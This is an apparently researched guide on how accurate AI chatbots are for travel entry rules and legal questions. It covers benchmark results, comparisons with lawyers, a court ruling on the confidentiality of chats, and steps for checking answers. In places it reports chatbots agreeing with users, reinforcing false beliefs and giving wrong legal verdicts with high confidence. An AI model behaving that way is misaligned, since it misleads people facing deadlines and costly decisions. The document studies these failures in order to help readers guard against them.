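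### How to read an accuracy score

Error rates depend on what the tester counts. Travel News' *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray* reports a test in which 90% of AI-written itineraries contained at least one error, such as an 8 a.m. breakfast at a Tokyo café that opens at noon. This figure is hard to compare with the much better Which? scores because an itinerary, like a list of entry requirements, contains many details that could be wrong. A chatbot that gets 90% of recommendations right would still make at least one mistake in about 88% of itineraries with 20 recommendations, if its errors were independent.

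Scores also give minor and serious errors the same weight. On a checklist, failing to mention a helpline can lower the score as much as getting an appeal deadline wrong. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know how often it makes serious errors, and most tests do not report those separately. Georgia Appleseed's harm flags are an exception.

The system tested may differ from the one people use. Which? typed its questions into the public versions of the tools, while Majithia and colleagues reached the models through developer connections, which lack some features of the public products. When the fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots in a similar way, OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience, and Google complained about the use of outdated models. The objection is fair, although both companies have an interest in dismissing poor results. A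 test could also overstate accuracy by using a stronger model than people get for free.

Old scores are a poor guide to current models. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* asked many models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could qualify for SNAP. The answer depends on the state and the household. Newer models did much better. One question cannot establish a general trend, but the best scores on the Vals AI test also rose within months.

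A chatbot with a high accuracy score can still be too risky to rely on for an important decision. If a mistake would cost a traveller £1,000 and the chatbot has a 5% chance of making it, the average loss is £50. Most people would spend five minutes on a government website to avoid that. The same 5% chance hardly matters for a question about tipping customs in Lisbon.

### The missing test of visa answers

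There seems to be no good published test of how often chatbots state entry rules correctly. This is surprising, since the question is common and the airlines' database could supply the correct answers.

The nearest attempt to measure this is *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, from ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply to universities abroad. One of its sample questions asks whether someone with a certain passport can enter two countries without a visa. An answer is correct only if it matches both countries' current rules, partly correct if it is right about one and vague or outdated about the other, and wrong if it says the traveller can enter without a visa where one is required.

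That is a sensible way to mark such answers, but the results are weak evidence of how chatbots do in ordinary use. For questions that depend on current rules, ApplyBoard gave the models official pages and its own help articles, so it mostly tested whether they could read the right page, whereas an ordinary traveller's chatbot has to find that page first. The company also keeps the questions private and does not report a separate score for visas.

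Other tests give less direct evidence of how often chatbots answer the public's questions correctly. *WorldTravel* (2026) asked models to plan trips in five European cities under constraints such as opening hours and budgets. GPT-5.2 produced a workable plan for 32.7% of tasks when it received the information as text, compared with 77.9% for people on a sample of 30 tasks. A model could fail that test and still correctly answer a question about who needs a visa for Italy. *ImmigrationQA* covers US immigration procedure, but an AI judge graded only 101 of its 993 test questions.

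A good test would start with a fair sample of journeys. Roughly 200 passports and 200 destinations make about 40,000 combinations, even before adding transit points, purposes and lengths of stay. Many are easy, such as a German going to Spain. Testers should report one score weighted by how many people make each journey and another for difficult cases, including dual citizens, recent rule changes and separate tickets. With only the weighted score, a chatbot could rate well because it handles popular routes, even if it regularly gives wrong answers to people with less common passports.

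The answer key should come from Timatic, the database airlines use to check travel documents, and from the destination's government, both consulted on the day of the test. A specialist should settle any conflicts. An answer that matches an outdated government page should not count as correct, because the airline decides who boards.

Test questions should resemble the ones travellers really ask. Some should leave out the traveller's nationality, to see whether the chatbot asks for it. Others should say "visa" when the traveller also needs a travel authorisation. Testers should mark each answer by whether a traveller who relied on it would get through check-in, so a true answer that fails to mention a required ESTA counts as a failure. They should report false reassurance, such as "no visa needed" when one is required, separately from false alarms, which usually harm the traveller less.

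Testers should put each question to the free and paid versions of several assistants, with search on and off, more than once and in different words. About 450 randomly chosen journeys would be enough to estimate an error rate near 5% to within two percentage points. Comparing results for particular passports would take many more. The testers should also give the same questions to people using an ordinary search engine, because a 5% error rate would be an improvement if those people got 15% wrong.

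## How chatbots compare with lawyers, official sources and no advice

A chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong is a poor substitute for a good solicitor, but it may do better than a friend's guess or an overstretched helpline. For many people the realistic alternative is to do nothing, which can also leave them worse off.

### Chatbots and practising lawyers on the same questions

The best-known comparison with lawyers is *VLAIR* (2025), a study of legal research by Vals AI, which also runs the Public Benefits Bench. US law firms helped write 200 questions with model answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three products made for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what produced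 them.

Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. These scores are percentages of the available points, not of questions answered correctly.

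The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. Vals AI thinks they had an advantage where a question required context, judgement or a comparison of several jurisdictions. One question asked about a buyer's rights in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that this concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered it as a question about property.

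Elsewhere the lawyers lost marks for being brief. They scored 18% on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profits because they did not properly explain the exceptions, while the AI products scored at least 80%. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero overall than the AI products. So part of the gap came from incomplete answers, which are less dangerous than completely wrong ones if the missing part is minor.

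Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Vals AI reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that when the lawyers were ahead, they led by an average of nine. Those numbers would put AI at least 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap in overall scores was between five and nine points. The overall scores are safer to quote.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* argues that the lawyers had no strong incentive to spend long on each question and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. They would probably have done better with such an incentive and a partner's review, though a client on a small budget may not get that level of care either.

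The results leave out the largest vendors. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. This rule let companies keep poor results private. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. These problems are serious for a law firm choosing software but matter less to the public, who mostly use general-purpose assistants, although OpenAI could also have withdrawn ChatGPT.

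No one seems to have repeated the comparison with lawyers in 2026. The closest successor, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), sets harder research tasks but reports no score for lawyers. By August the best model, Claude Opus 5, had earned 91% of the marks, but only 55% of its answers contained everything the legal experts considered essential. Family law and immigration were among the weaker areas, although only 11 questions concerned immigration. The 55% is hard to judge without a score for lawyers, because a busy lawyer might also leave out one essential point in ten.

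Thomson Reuters has since published its own evaluation, in which experienced attorneys reviewed its CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which also designed the benchmark, so this evaluation does not make up for the company's absence from the independent study.

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared AI models with a human expert on a task closer to what the public needs, advising a client with a consumer complaint. Every model outscored the expert. But the study used only one expert for this comparison, so the result may reflect that person's ability more than that of lawyers in general.

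### A well-posed question and a person's own account

The questions in the 2025 study were easier to research than most people's problems because someone had already identified the legal issue and the jurisdiction. Many ended with an instruction such as "Search California primary law". A tenant or dismissed worker typically does not know which facts matter legally. For similar reasons, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) treats bar exam results as a poor guide to whether a chatbot can advise people competently.

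*LexPilot* measured how much people leave out when they describe a legal problem. Eight law students and eight students with no legal training read summaries of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. They then wrote to an imaginary legal assistant from memory, as if they were the person bringing the claim. The answer in each case depended on two key facts. The law students included 87% of these facts and the others 68%, although their messages were similar in length. Of the untrained students' messages, 44% lacked at least one key fact, compared with 21% of the law students'.

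The researchers gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models. Only 4% to 7% of their replies mentioned that information was missing, and 34% to 41% predicted the outcome outright. In one case, a farmer asked whether he could sue a neighbour for taking his cornstalks. He mentioned a document the two had signed after an earlier dispute, but not what was in it. Kimi K2.5 answered that he could "absolutely" sue, although the document might have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

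Newer models did somewhat better when the researchers instructed them to ask for missing facts. Even then, their predictions of the court's decision were on average 24% worse than when they had all the facts from the start.

A competent lawyer would have asked to see the document. The lawyers in the 2025 study could not ask questions, which removed one of the main reasons for hiring a lawyer. A more useful test for the public would have the same confused client consult a chatbot and a lawyer, let both ask questions, and have experts mark the advice without knowing its source.

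### Official sources make mistakes too

An official web page is usually a better source than a chatbot for entry rules. An official page was right about Honduras when Google's AI answer was wrong, although Smartraveller's page on Chile was out of date for a time. Advice from government staff can be much less reliable.

Auditors made 167 test calls to Canada's tax agency with general questions between February and May 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that staff answered accurately just over half the time on business taxes and benefits, but only 17% of the time on individual taxes. The auditors waited 33 minutes on average to reach someone.

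The agency's own chatbot, Charlie, also did badly. It answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five, according to an audit passage that a member of parliament read out in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*. Six questions are far too few to rank the tools, and it is unclear from the passage whether the phone staff were asked the same ones. Still, someone who calls a government helpline because they distrust ChatGPT may wait longer and get a worse answer.

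### What people with a legal problem want from a chatbot

The law reform charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 about how they use chatbots in real disputes. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them (43%) reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The respondents came from an online panel, so the survey may overstate use among the general public.

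Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. They most often asked directly about their rights and options, on matters such as faulty goods, tenancy deposits and dismissal. Many wanted help with writing. One person asked for a script to use on the phone after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a former home. Others had a lawyer and used the chatbot to understand or check that lawyer's work. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

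Some users also wanted reassurance. They described feeling frightened or "lost and powerless", or asked the chatbot to agree that they had a claim. JUSTICE worries that people who seek reassurance and legal help in the same conversation may get less reliable advice, because chatbots trained to be warm may be more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users turned to 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and they were somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. These figures don't fully support JUSTICE's conclusion that chatbot users received explanations, drafting help and reassurance that they evidently could not get elsewhere. Some may have had other help available but found the chatbot quicker.

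Chatbot users were less likely to have asked a solicitor (34%, against 45% of non-users). Chatbots may be replacing some solicitors, or people who cannot afford a solicitor may be trying a chatbot instead. The chatbot users may also have had smaller disputes. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and JUSTICE has not yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies.

### When the alternative is no lawyer, or a fake one

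The strongest argument for imperfect chatbots is that many people get very little other help. In 2022, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems (cited in Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, *Credible, Not Always Correct*, 2026). In England and Wales, a 2012 law cut legal aid for many housing, benefits, family and immigration matters, and some areas now have no legal aid provider.

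Anthropic, which makes Claude, seems to have moved towards this argument. According to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Anthropic's 2023 guidelines for Claude favoured suggesting a lawyer over appearing to give specific legal advice. The 2026 version compares Claude to a "brilliant friend" who has a lawyer's knowledge and speaks frankly.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people with legal matters. Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI in their own legal matter, usually to draft a letter or court document. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law. Of the 133 posts about a dispute with an opponent, 53 described a good result and five a bad one. However, people like to post about their victories, and nobody checked the results. Users reported good results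 in 26% of disputes with an individual who had a lawyer, compared with 50% when the individual had none.

Human advisers don't always give honest advice, particularly to immigrants. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, analysed more than 6,200 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about immigration scams. The commission received about 960 a year from the start of 2021 until the November 2024 election, and nearly 2,000 in 2025. Reported losses over five years totalled at least $94.4 million. The true total is probably higher, since many victims fear that reporting a scam will get them deported.

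Jasmir Urbina, an asylum seeker from Nicaragua, paid nearly $10,000 to a woman on WhatsApp who claimed to be a lawyer with Catholic Charities. After a staged video hearing, the woman told her she had won residency and could skip her real court date in November 2025. Urbina realised within days that she had been deceived and told the authorities. Immigration officers arrested her at her next check-in and deported her in January.

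A mainstream chatbot would very probably have told Urbina to attend the hearing, and it would not have taken her savings. But she was looking for someone who could represent her and obtain papers, which a chatbot can't do. AI may also have helped the fraud, since the supposed lawyer's photograph appears to be AI-generated. A chatbot could protect people like Urbina by giving a second opinion on what a supposed lawyer tells them, but only if they think to ask for one.

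### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The main objection to the access argument is that people without advice often do something reasonably safe, such as attending a hearing, and a wrong answer from a chatbot can lead them to skip it. Whether a chatbot helps therefore depends on how often it is right and on what the person would have done without it.

Suppose a tenant is about to give up on a £600 deposit. A correct answer would recover the money, while a wrong one would waste £200 in fees. If the chatbot has more than a 25% chance of being right, the tenant gains on average from asking it, because 200/(600 + 200) = 0.25. Suppose instead that someone who would otherwise attend an immigration hearing asks whether they can miss it, and the chatbot says yes. If that is correct, they save a day's pay, say £100. If it is wrong, they may lose the right to stay in the country. Even if they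 valued staying at only £50,000, the chatbot would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time to justify relying on it.

Most chatbots would easily pass the first test, but no published score is close to passing the second. The access argument is therefore strongest for people who would otherwise abandon a claim, and weak for those who already have a safe option.

A wrong answer does more harm when it shows no sign of doubt. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and asked how confident they were. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least nine out of ten in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. These are probably shares of all answers, since each percentage matches a whole number of answers out of 60. The chatbots often applied rules that later amendments had changed.

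Partly correct answers can also mislead, which is why Vals AI reports the share of complete answers first. This problem could be common. Claude Opus 5 earned 91% of the marks but left something essential out of 45% of its answers, so many of those incomplete answers must have been mostly right.

### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using short pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote half of the advice, and three specialist lawyers wrote the other half. In the first two experiments, 178 participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece.

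| Experiment | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. When they knew it, the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was modest, at most half a point on a nine-point scale. Participants gave all the advice high ratings, which may be more worrying because it suggests that people would act on almost any paragraph that sounds competent.

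In the third experiment, another 110 people tried to judge whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each piece of advice. Given one piece from each, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings do not prove that people preferred worse advice. But in one of their examples, a user asked about a "Road Traffic Offenses law", and no UK act has that name. ChatGPT repeated the name and advised as if the law existed. The lawyer worked out which act the user probably meant and explained the likely fine. ChatGPT's answer reads smoothly, and nothing in it would alert a reader who did not already know the law to the mistake.

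The experiment may also have disadvantaged the lawyers. They worked unpaid and wrote one-paragraph summaries, which lawyers rarely give to clients. ChatGPT's answers were shorter but used more complex language, and participants may have taken this as a sign of quality. The model is now old, and newer ones may write more persuasively.

More recent evidence from real disputes also suggests that people judge legal advice by how it sounds. Owens and colleagues found that only 17% of the 153 Reddit posts mentioned checking the AI's output independently, for example against another model, a legal source or a professional. In about 20%, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the output before acting on it. Many of the rest seem to have trusted advice that was specific, reassuring and written like a lawyer's letter. One user relied on an invented court address and nearly failed to serve papers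 on the person they were suing.

The 17% is a minimum, because people may check an answer without mentioning it in a post. It is consistent with the JUSTICE survey, in which chatbot users consulted nearly four sources on average, since someone can ask a chatbot, a relative and Citizens Advice about the same dispute without comparing their answers.

Asking strangers online is also an uncertain safeguard. Owens and colleagues found that two-thirds of the comments they examined on legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, but posts there received only 2.5 comments on average. Posts on AI forums averaged 38 comments, but only about one in nine discussed the substance. Many of the rest encouraged the poster, went off topic or questioned whether the story was real.

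## How to check an answer before acting on it

The airline decides whether a passenger can board, and a court or agency decides whether an appeal is in time. Other forum users can't settle either question, so a good check ends with the airline, court or agency itself, or with the rules it applies. A chatbot can still help by listing what to look up and explaining official wording.

### Checking entry rules

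The Australian government tells travellers to double-check AI answers. The best time to do so is before paying for anything non-refundable, in this order:

1. Describe the whole journey. The question should give every nationality the traveller holds, the type of passport and its expiry date, the route with all changes of plane, the purpose and the dates. It should also mention separate tickets and any border the traveller will cross by land or sea. This stops the chatbot from guessing a missing fact.
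2. Turn on web search. This catches rules that changed after the model's training ended, although the search may find an old page.
3. Ask for every document, authorisation and condition needed to board each flight and cross each border. "Do I need a visa?" invites the kind of answer Mery Caldass reported, which was true but left out the ESTA.
4. Open the destination government's own page and look for the date of its last update. This catches invented rules and pages that the chatbot misread. An old date doesn't prove that the rule has changed, but it is a reason to look for a newer notice.
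5. Confirm with the airline or its online document checker. This catches mistakes on the official page. NBAA (2025), a trade body for business aviation, notes that carriers in the US visa waiver scheme are responsible for making sure that passengers' documents are up to date.
6. Check again about two weeks before departure. This catches changes made since booking and usually leaves time to get an electronic visa.

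The last step matters most when a change is already planned. McCarthy reported in *Europe Delays Start of ETIAS Until at Least 2027* (July 2026) that the EU would announce the start date of its new travel authorisation several months ahead. Someone booking a summer 2027 trip to Italy could get a correct answer today and still need another document by the time they leave.

### Example: a Spanish citizen flying to Puerto Rico

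A good question from someone in Madrid planning a holiday in Puerto Rico would be: "I am a Spanish citizen with no other nationality. My passport has a chip and expires in 2031. I am flying direct from Madrid to San Juan on 10 February 2027 for a holiday and flying home on 20 February. List every document and authorisation I need to board and every condition I must meet, with a link to the official page for each."

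With search on, a current chatbot will probably mention the ESTA. The traveller should then open the US State Department's page on the Visa Waiver Program, which applies because Puerto Rico has the same immigration rules as the mainland. There they can confirm that Spain is in the programme and that travellers need an approved ESTA before boarding. They also need a passport with a chip, normally valid for six months after they plan to leave the United States, though some countries are exempt from the six-month rule. A passport that expires in 2031 is valid for long enough, but someone whose passport expires in June 2027 would have to check whether Spain is exempt.

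The same page lists people who cannot use the programme. With few exceptions, anyone who has been to Cuba since 12 January 2021 or also holds Cuban nationality needs a visa. So does anyone who has visited Iran, Iraq or any of six other countries since March 2011. Even a careful question may leave out such details, because few people would think to mention an old beach holiday in Cuba when asking about Puerto Rico. A chatbot that answered "no visa, just an ESTA" would be wrong for these travellers, who would need to apply for a visa at a US embassy.

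The programme covers holidays but not paid work or journalism, so a travel blogger with a paid assignment should ask the embassy first. A recent visa refusal can also lead to a refused ESTA application.

The ESTA fee shows why a page's date is worth checking. A June 2026 copy of *Visa Waiver Program and ESTA application*, a US government information page dated 19 July 2024, still listed the fee as $21. It had risen to $40 on 30 September 2025, according to MIT's *CBP to Increase I-94, ESTA, and EVUS Fees, Effective September 30, 2025* (2025). U.S. Customs and Border Protection's official notice, *Certain DHS Immigration Fees Required by HR–1* (2025), then adjusted the fee for inflation, bringing it to $40.27 from 1 January 2026, according to VisasNews' *U.S.: ESTA fees to increase (again)*. The adjustment happens every year, so the fee may be slightly different by February 2027.

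If an ESTA application costs much more than the official fee, the traveller is probably on the wrong website. HSToday, a US homeland security news site, relayed a warning from the border agency about companies that charge to help with ESTA applications, some through websites that imitate the agency's. Real US government addresses end in ".gov". The form may also change. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gave notice of a revision to the information ESTA collects, so following the live form is safer than relying on a chatbot's summary of the questions.

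The border agency strongly recommends checking ESTA status before making any reservations. A decision can take up to 72 hours, and an approval generally lasts two years, or until the passport expires if that is sooner. Applying costs about $40, and a traveler who applies before booking won't lose the price of a plane ticket if refused.

The traveller then confirms the list with the airline and repeats the check in late January. If they switch to a cheaper flight through Toronto, they have to start again, because they will also need a Canadian eTA to change planes there.

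### Checking a legal answer

Legal questions need a similar order, but the person usually has to supply more facts and do more reading:

1. State the jurisdiction, the dates and what the documents contain. It is better to copy the important paragraph of a contract or decision letter than to summarise it, because people without legal training often leave out the fact that matters. This step catches answers based on another country's law or on the wrong version of a rule.
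2. Ask which facts would change the answer. Chatbots often fail to ask for missing facts on their own. The wording should be neutral, such as "Did my landlord break the law?", because chatbots tend to agree with their users.
3. Read the statute or case that the chatbot cites. The name and the citation number must both match, since the number of an invented case can belong to a real one. The reader should then find the passage that supports the claim and check that the law was in force on the relevant date. Asking the chatbot whether the case is real doesn't count as a check, as the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman discovered.
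4. Confirm any deadline with the court or agency, preferably in writing. This catches a wrong time limit or a wrong starting date. Court staff can usually explain a time limit, although they can't advise anyone on whether to bring a case.
5. Decide whether to see a licensed adviser. This is the only step likely to catch a poor choice between several lawful options, such as appealing, settling or starting again.

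The fifth decision is listed last but should be made early, because an adviser who first sees a case two days before the deadline can do much less with it. Someone who could lose their home, immigration status or contact with their children should look for an adviser on the first day and do the other steps while waiting for an appointment.

### Example: a refused visa and an appeal deadline

Suppose a Moroccan woman in Casablanca applies for a UK visa to join her British husband. The Home Office refuses the visa in a letter dated Friday 8 January 2027, which she receives on Monday 11 January. She asks a chatbot, "How long do I have to appeal a UK visa refusal?"

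The correct answer depends on where she is and what kind of visa she wanted, and her question doesn't include enough detail to determine it. A person outside the UK generally has 28 days to appeal after receiving the decision, while a person inside the UK generally has 14 days from the date the Home Office sent it. Someone who wanted only a visitor visa generally has no right of appeal.

A better question would include her visa type, the country she is in, both dates and the exact wording of the letter's paragraph on appeals, but leave out her name and reference number. She should also ask which facts would change the deadline. A good reply would mention where she is and when the letter reached her. If it raises a point she doesn't understand, she can ask an adviser about it.

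Next she reads the rule itself on the UK's official legislation website, where the time limits are in rule 19 of the immigration tribunal's procedure rules. Under that rule the tribunal must *receive* the appeal in time, so posting a form on the last day would be too late. A chatbot's summary could easily leave that out.

Counting 28 days from 11 January gives Monday 8 February, while counting from the date on the letter gives Friday 5 February. She probably has until the later date, but she might have to prove when the letter arrived, so she should treat 5 February as the deadline and file well before it. She should then ask the tribunal to confirm the time limit. If its answer differs from the letter, she should work to the earlier date until someone explains the difference.

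The chatbot may suggest that she apply again instead of appealing. That can be sensible if her only mistake was leaving out a payslip. But she would have to pay the fee again, and a new application doesn't extend the deadline for appealing the old refusal. The choice depends on how strong her evidence is and why the Home Office rejected it. Because her family life is at stake, this is a case for a lawyer or a registered immigration adviser. The regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority, publishes a register that her husband can search.

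If she discovers the deadline only after it has passed, she should still file at once, explain the delay and ask for more time. The tribunal can allow a late appeal but doesn't have to.

### Whether a chat about a legal case is confidential

If a user gives a chatbot all the facts of a legal dispute, the other side may later be able to read them. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) in New York ruled on 10 February that prosecutors could inspect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, and gave written reasons a week later. Rakoff believed this was the first American ruling on the question.

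Bradley Heppner, a company executive, pleaded not guilty to defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff held that Heppner's chats with Claude failed at least two of these requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did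 not make them privileged.

The judge found the third part, whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, harder to decide. He relied partly on Claude telling prosecutors, when they asked, that it could not give formal legal advice. That is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted from Claude months earlier, but the outcome did not depend on it.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time.

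According to a footnote that may matter most to ordinary clients, if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into the chatbot, he had given up the privilege. At least one person in the JUSTICE survey had pasted an email from their lawyer into a chatbot.

The ruling has limits. It comes from one trial court, so other judges can disagree, just as Rakoff declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district. It concerned a criminal case and a publicly available chatbot with a particular privacy policy. The judge also suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because Claude might then have counted as their agent. *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, rejects the claim that using AI on a legal matter automatically gives up privilege. The firm believes the judge only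 applied the ordinary rules.

AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court did protect work prepared with AI. It suggests that courts may treat business versions of chatbots differently if their terms include confidentiality. Those terms could answer the judge's point about the privacy policy, but a business version of Claude is still not a lawyer. People who represent themselves in American civil cases may have more protection, because the federal rules cover documents that a party prepares for litigation without a lawyer. Other countries have their own rules on privilege.

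Someone asking about a holiday visa has little reason to worry about what the chat reveals. A person who faces a criminal investigation or a lawsuit should ask a lawyer before discussing the facts with a public chatbot, and shouldn't paste in the lawyer's advice. A general question such as "What is the time limit for an unfair dismissal claim in England?" reveals very little. Deleting old chats is risky, because destroying possible evidence can itself be an offence.

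### What a second chatbot can reveal

Asking a second chatbot takes a minute and can expose a problem. If one answer is "28 days" and the other is "14 days", at least one is wrong or they rest on different assumptions. Asking each chatbot what its answer depends on may show that one answer assumes the applicant was in the UK.

Asking the same chatbot a question again can also reveal that its answer is uncertain. This works best in a new conversation, because in the old one the first answer is part of the model's input and the model may repeat it. Rewording the question helps too. If "I don't need a visa, do I?" and "Which visa do I need?" produce opposite answers, the chatbot is probably following the assumption in each question.

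Agreement between chatbots is weak evidence that an answer is right, because they learn from similar text, find the same web pages and receive the same incomplete question. When Which? tested six AI tools, all of them gave the same misleading impression of when airlines owe compensation, so comparing them would only have made a user more confident in the mistake.

Suppose two chatbots each get a yes-or-no question wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases and both right in 90.25%, so only about 0.3% of matching answers would be wrong. But if the second chatbot repeats the first one's mistakes 60% of the time, both are wrong in 3% of cases and right in 93%, so about 3.1% of matching answers are wrong. Getting the same answer from a second chatbot then reduces the risk of error only from 5% to about 3%, so opening the official page is a better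 use of time.

A second chatbot is useful for criticizing the first answer. The user can paste in that answer and the text of the official page, then ask which requirements the answer missed. Current models apply a rule well when they have its text, and the user can check any omission the second chatbot finds against the page.

### How much checking is worthwhile

If money can put the loss right, comparing the expected loss with the cost of checking is enough to decide whether to check. The expected loss is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by what the mistake would cost. With a 5% chance of error on a €1,500 trip, that is 0.05 × €1,500, or €75. If the traveller values their time at €24 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs €4.

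The check won't catch every mistake. If it catches four in five, it saves €60 on average, which is still fifteen times what it costs. In general, a check is worth making when

chance of error × loss × share of errors the check catches > cost of the check

The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable error rate for visa answers, but the result hardly depends on it. For the €1,500 trip, ten minutes of checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about one in 300 (0.33%), and no test of everyday questions has found a chatbot that reliable. Checking is not worthwhile for a €40 museum ticket, because a 5% chance of wasting it is an expected loss of €2, which is less than the ten minutes are worth.

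Expected loss is not a useful guide when a mistake can't be undone, because it is an average over many similar decisions. A frequent traveller who loses one trip in twenty can absorb the cost, but the woman in Casablanca has only one appeal against this refusal. If she misses it, the correct answers that nineteen other people got don't make up for her loss.

Such losses are also hard to price. Her expected loss might be €500 or €50,000, depending on how much she values living with her husband, and any figure would be arbitrary. Nobody can currently tell her whether the chance of error for her question is 0.1% or 1%. That tenfold difference matters little for a museum visit, but it matters a lot when the possible loss is very large.

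Someone with a tribunal case needs to confirm a chatbot's answer with the tribunal or a licensed adviser, however unlikely a mistake seems, and take the cautious option while waiting for a reply. That means filing by the earliest deadline that could apply and attending any hearing.

The price of a ticket doesn't always show which rule to use. A flight to a parent's funeral might cost only €90, but a traveller who lacks the right document can't go the following week instead.

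## What developers and public bodies can build in

Checking an assistant's answers protects only the people who do it, and many don't. Developers can build some protection into the assistant, and public bodies can improve the official pages it draws on. Each safeguard catches only some errors, and most make the assistant slower or more likely to decline to answer.

### Warnings and referrals

The easiest safeguard to add is a notice that the answer may be wrong, or a suggestion to see a lawyer. Neither makes the answer more accurate, and both help only if the user reads them and then checks the answer.

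Evidence suggests that fixed notices don't work well. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) reports that participants in user research at the UK's Department for Business and Trade skipped over banners marking a page as out of date. A notice that appears with every chatbot answer, including the correct ones, is probably even easier to ignore.

A referral can be more useful if it is specific. A refused visa applicant can do more with a link to the register of immigration advisers and a reminder of the appeal deadline than with "consult a professional". Adding these details costs the developer almost nothing, but a referral can't help people who can't afford an adviser. Which? and Georgia Appleseed looked at whether chatbots recommended professional help, but not at whether users then sought it.

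### Web search and the pages it finds

Web search is the main remedy for outdated training data. It raised most models' scores on food-benefit questions but lowered one model's. Searching also takes time, and the answer can still be wrong if the official page is wrong.

Di Tunno and Starr describe someone who asked Google how much it costs to set up a charity in the UK. An AI summary answered £40 by post or £13 online. Since 1 February 2026, incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online. The summary had taken its figures from a neglected gov.uk page that mentioned charities, while the main page on registering a company was correct. A user who clicked through to check would have found the same wrong fees on a government website. Even the newer fees would have been only a partial answer, because a charity doesn't have to be a company.

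The department found 150 guidance pages that had no owner, had not been updated for five years and had fewer than 11 views in that time. It redirected them, partly to stop AI systems from using them. Gov.uk had about 700,000 pages in February 2024, so this was a very small start. The department is also testing reviews at least every six months, with the next review date shown in a box on each page.

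Some evidence suggests that better pages lead to better answers. Copilot had wrongly stated that anyone letting out a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher. After the department published a page bringing together the relevant rules, Copilot correctly answered that it depends on several factors. This is one example, and Copilot may have changed for other reasons. One reader also pointed out that AI systems might still find copies of old pages in the National Archives, where the department sent some of its redirects.

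Correcting pages mainly takes staff time, and the work is ongoing. But a corrected page helps users of every assistant that draws on it, as well as people who don't use AI.

### Asking for missing facts

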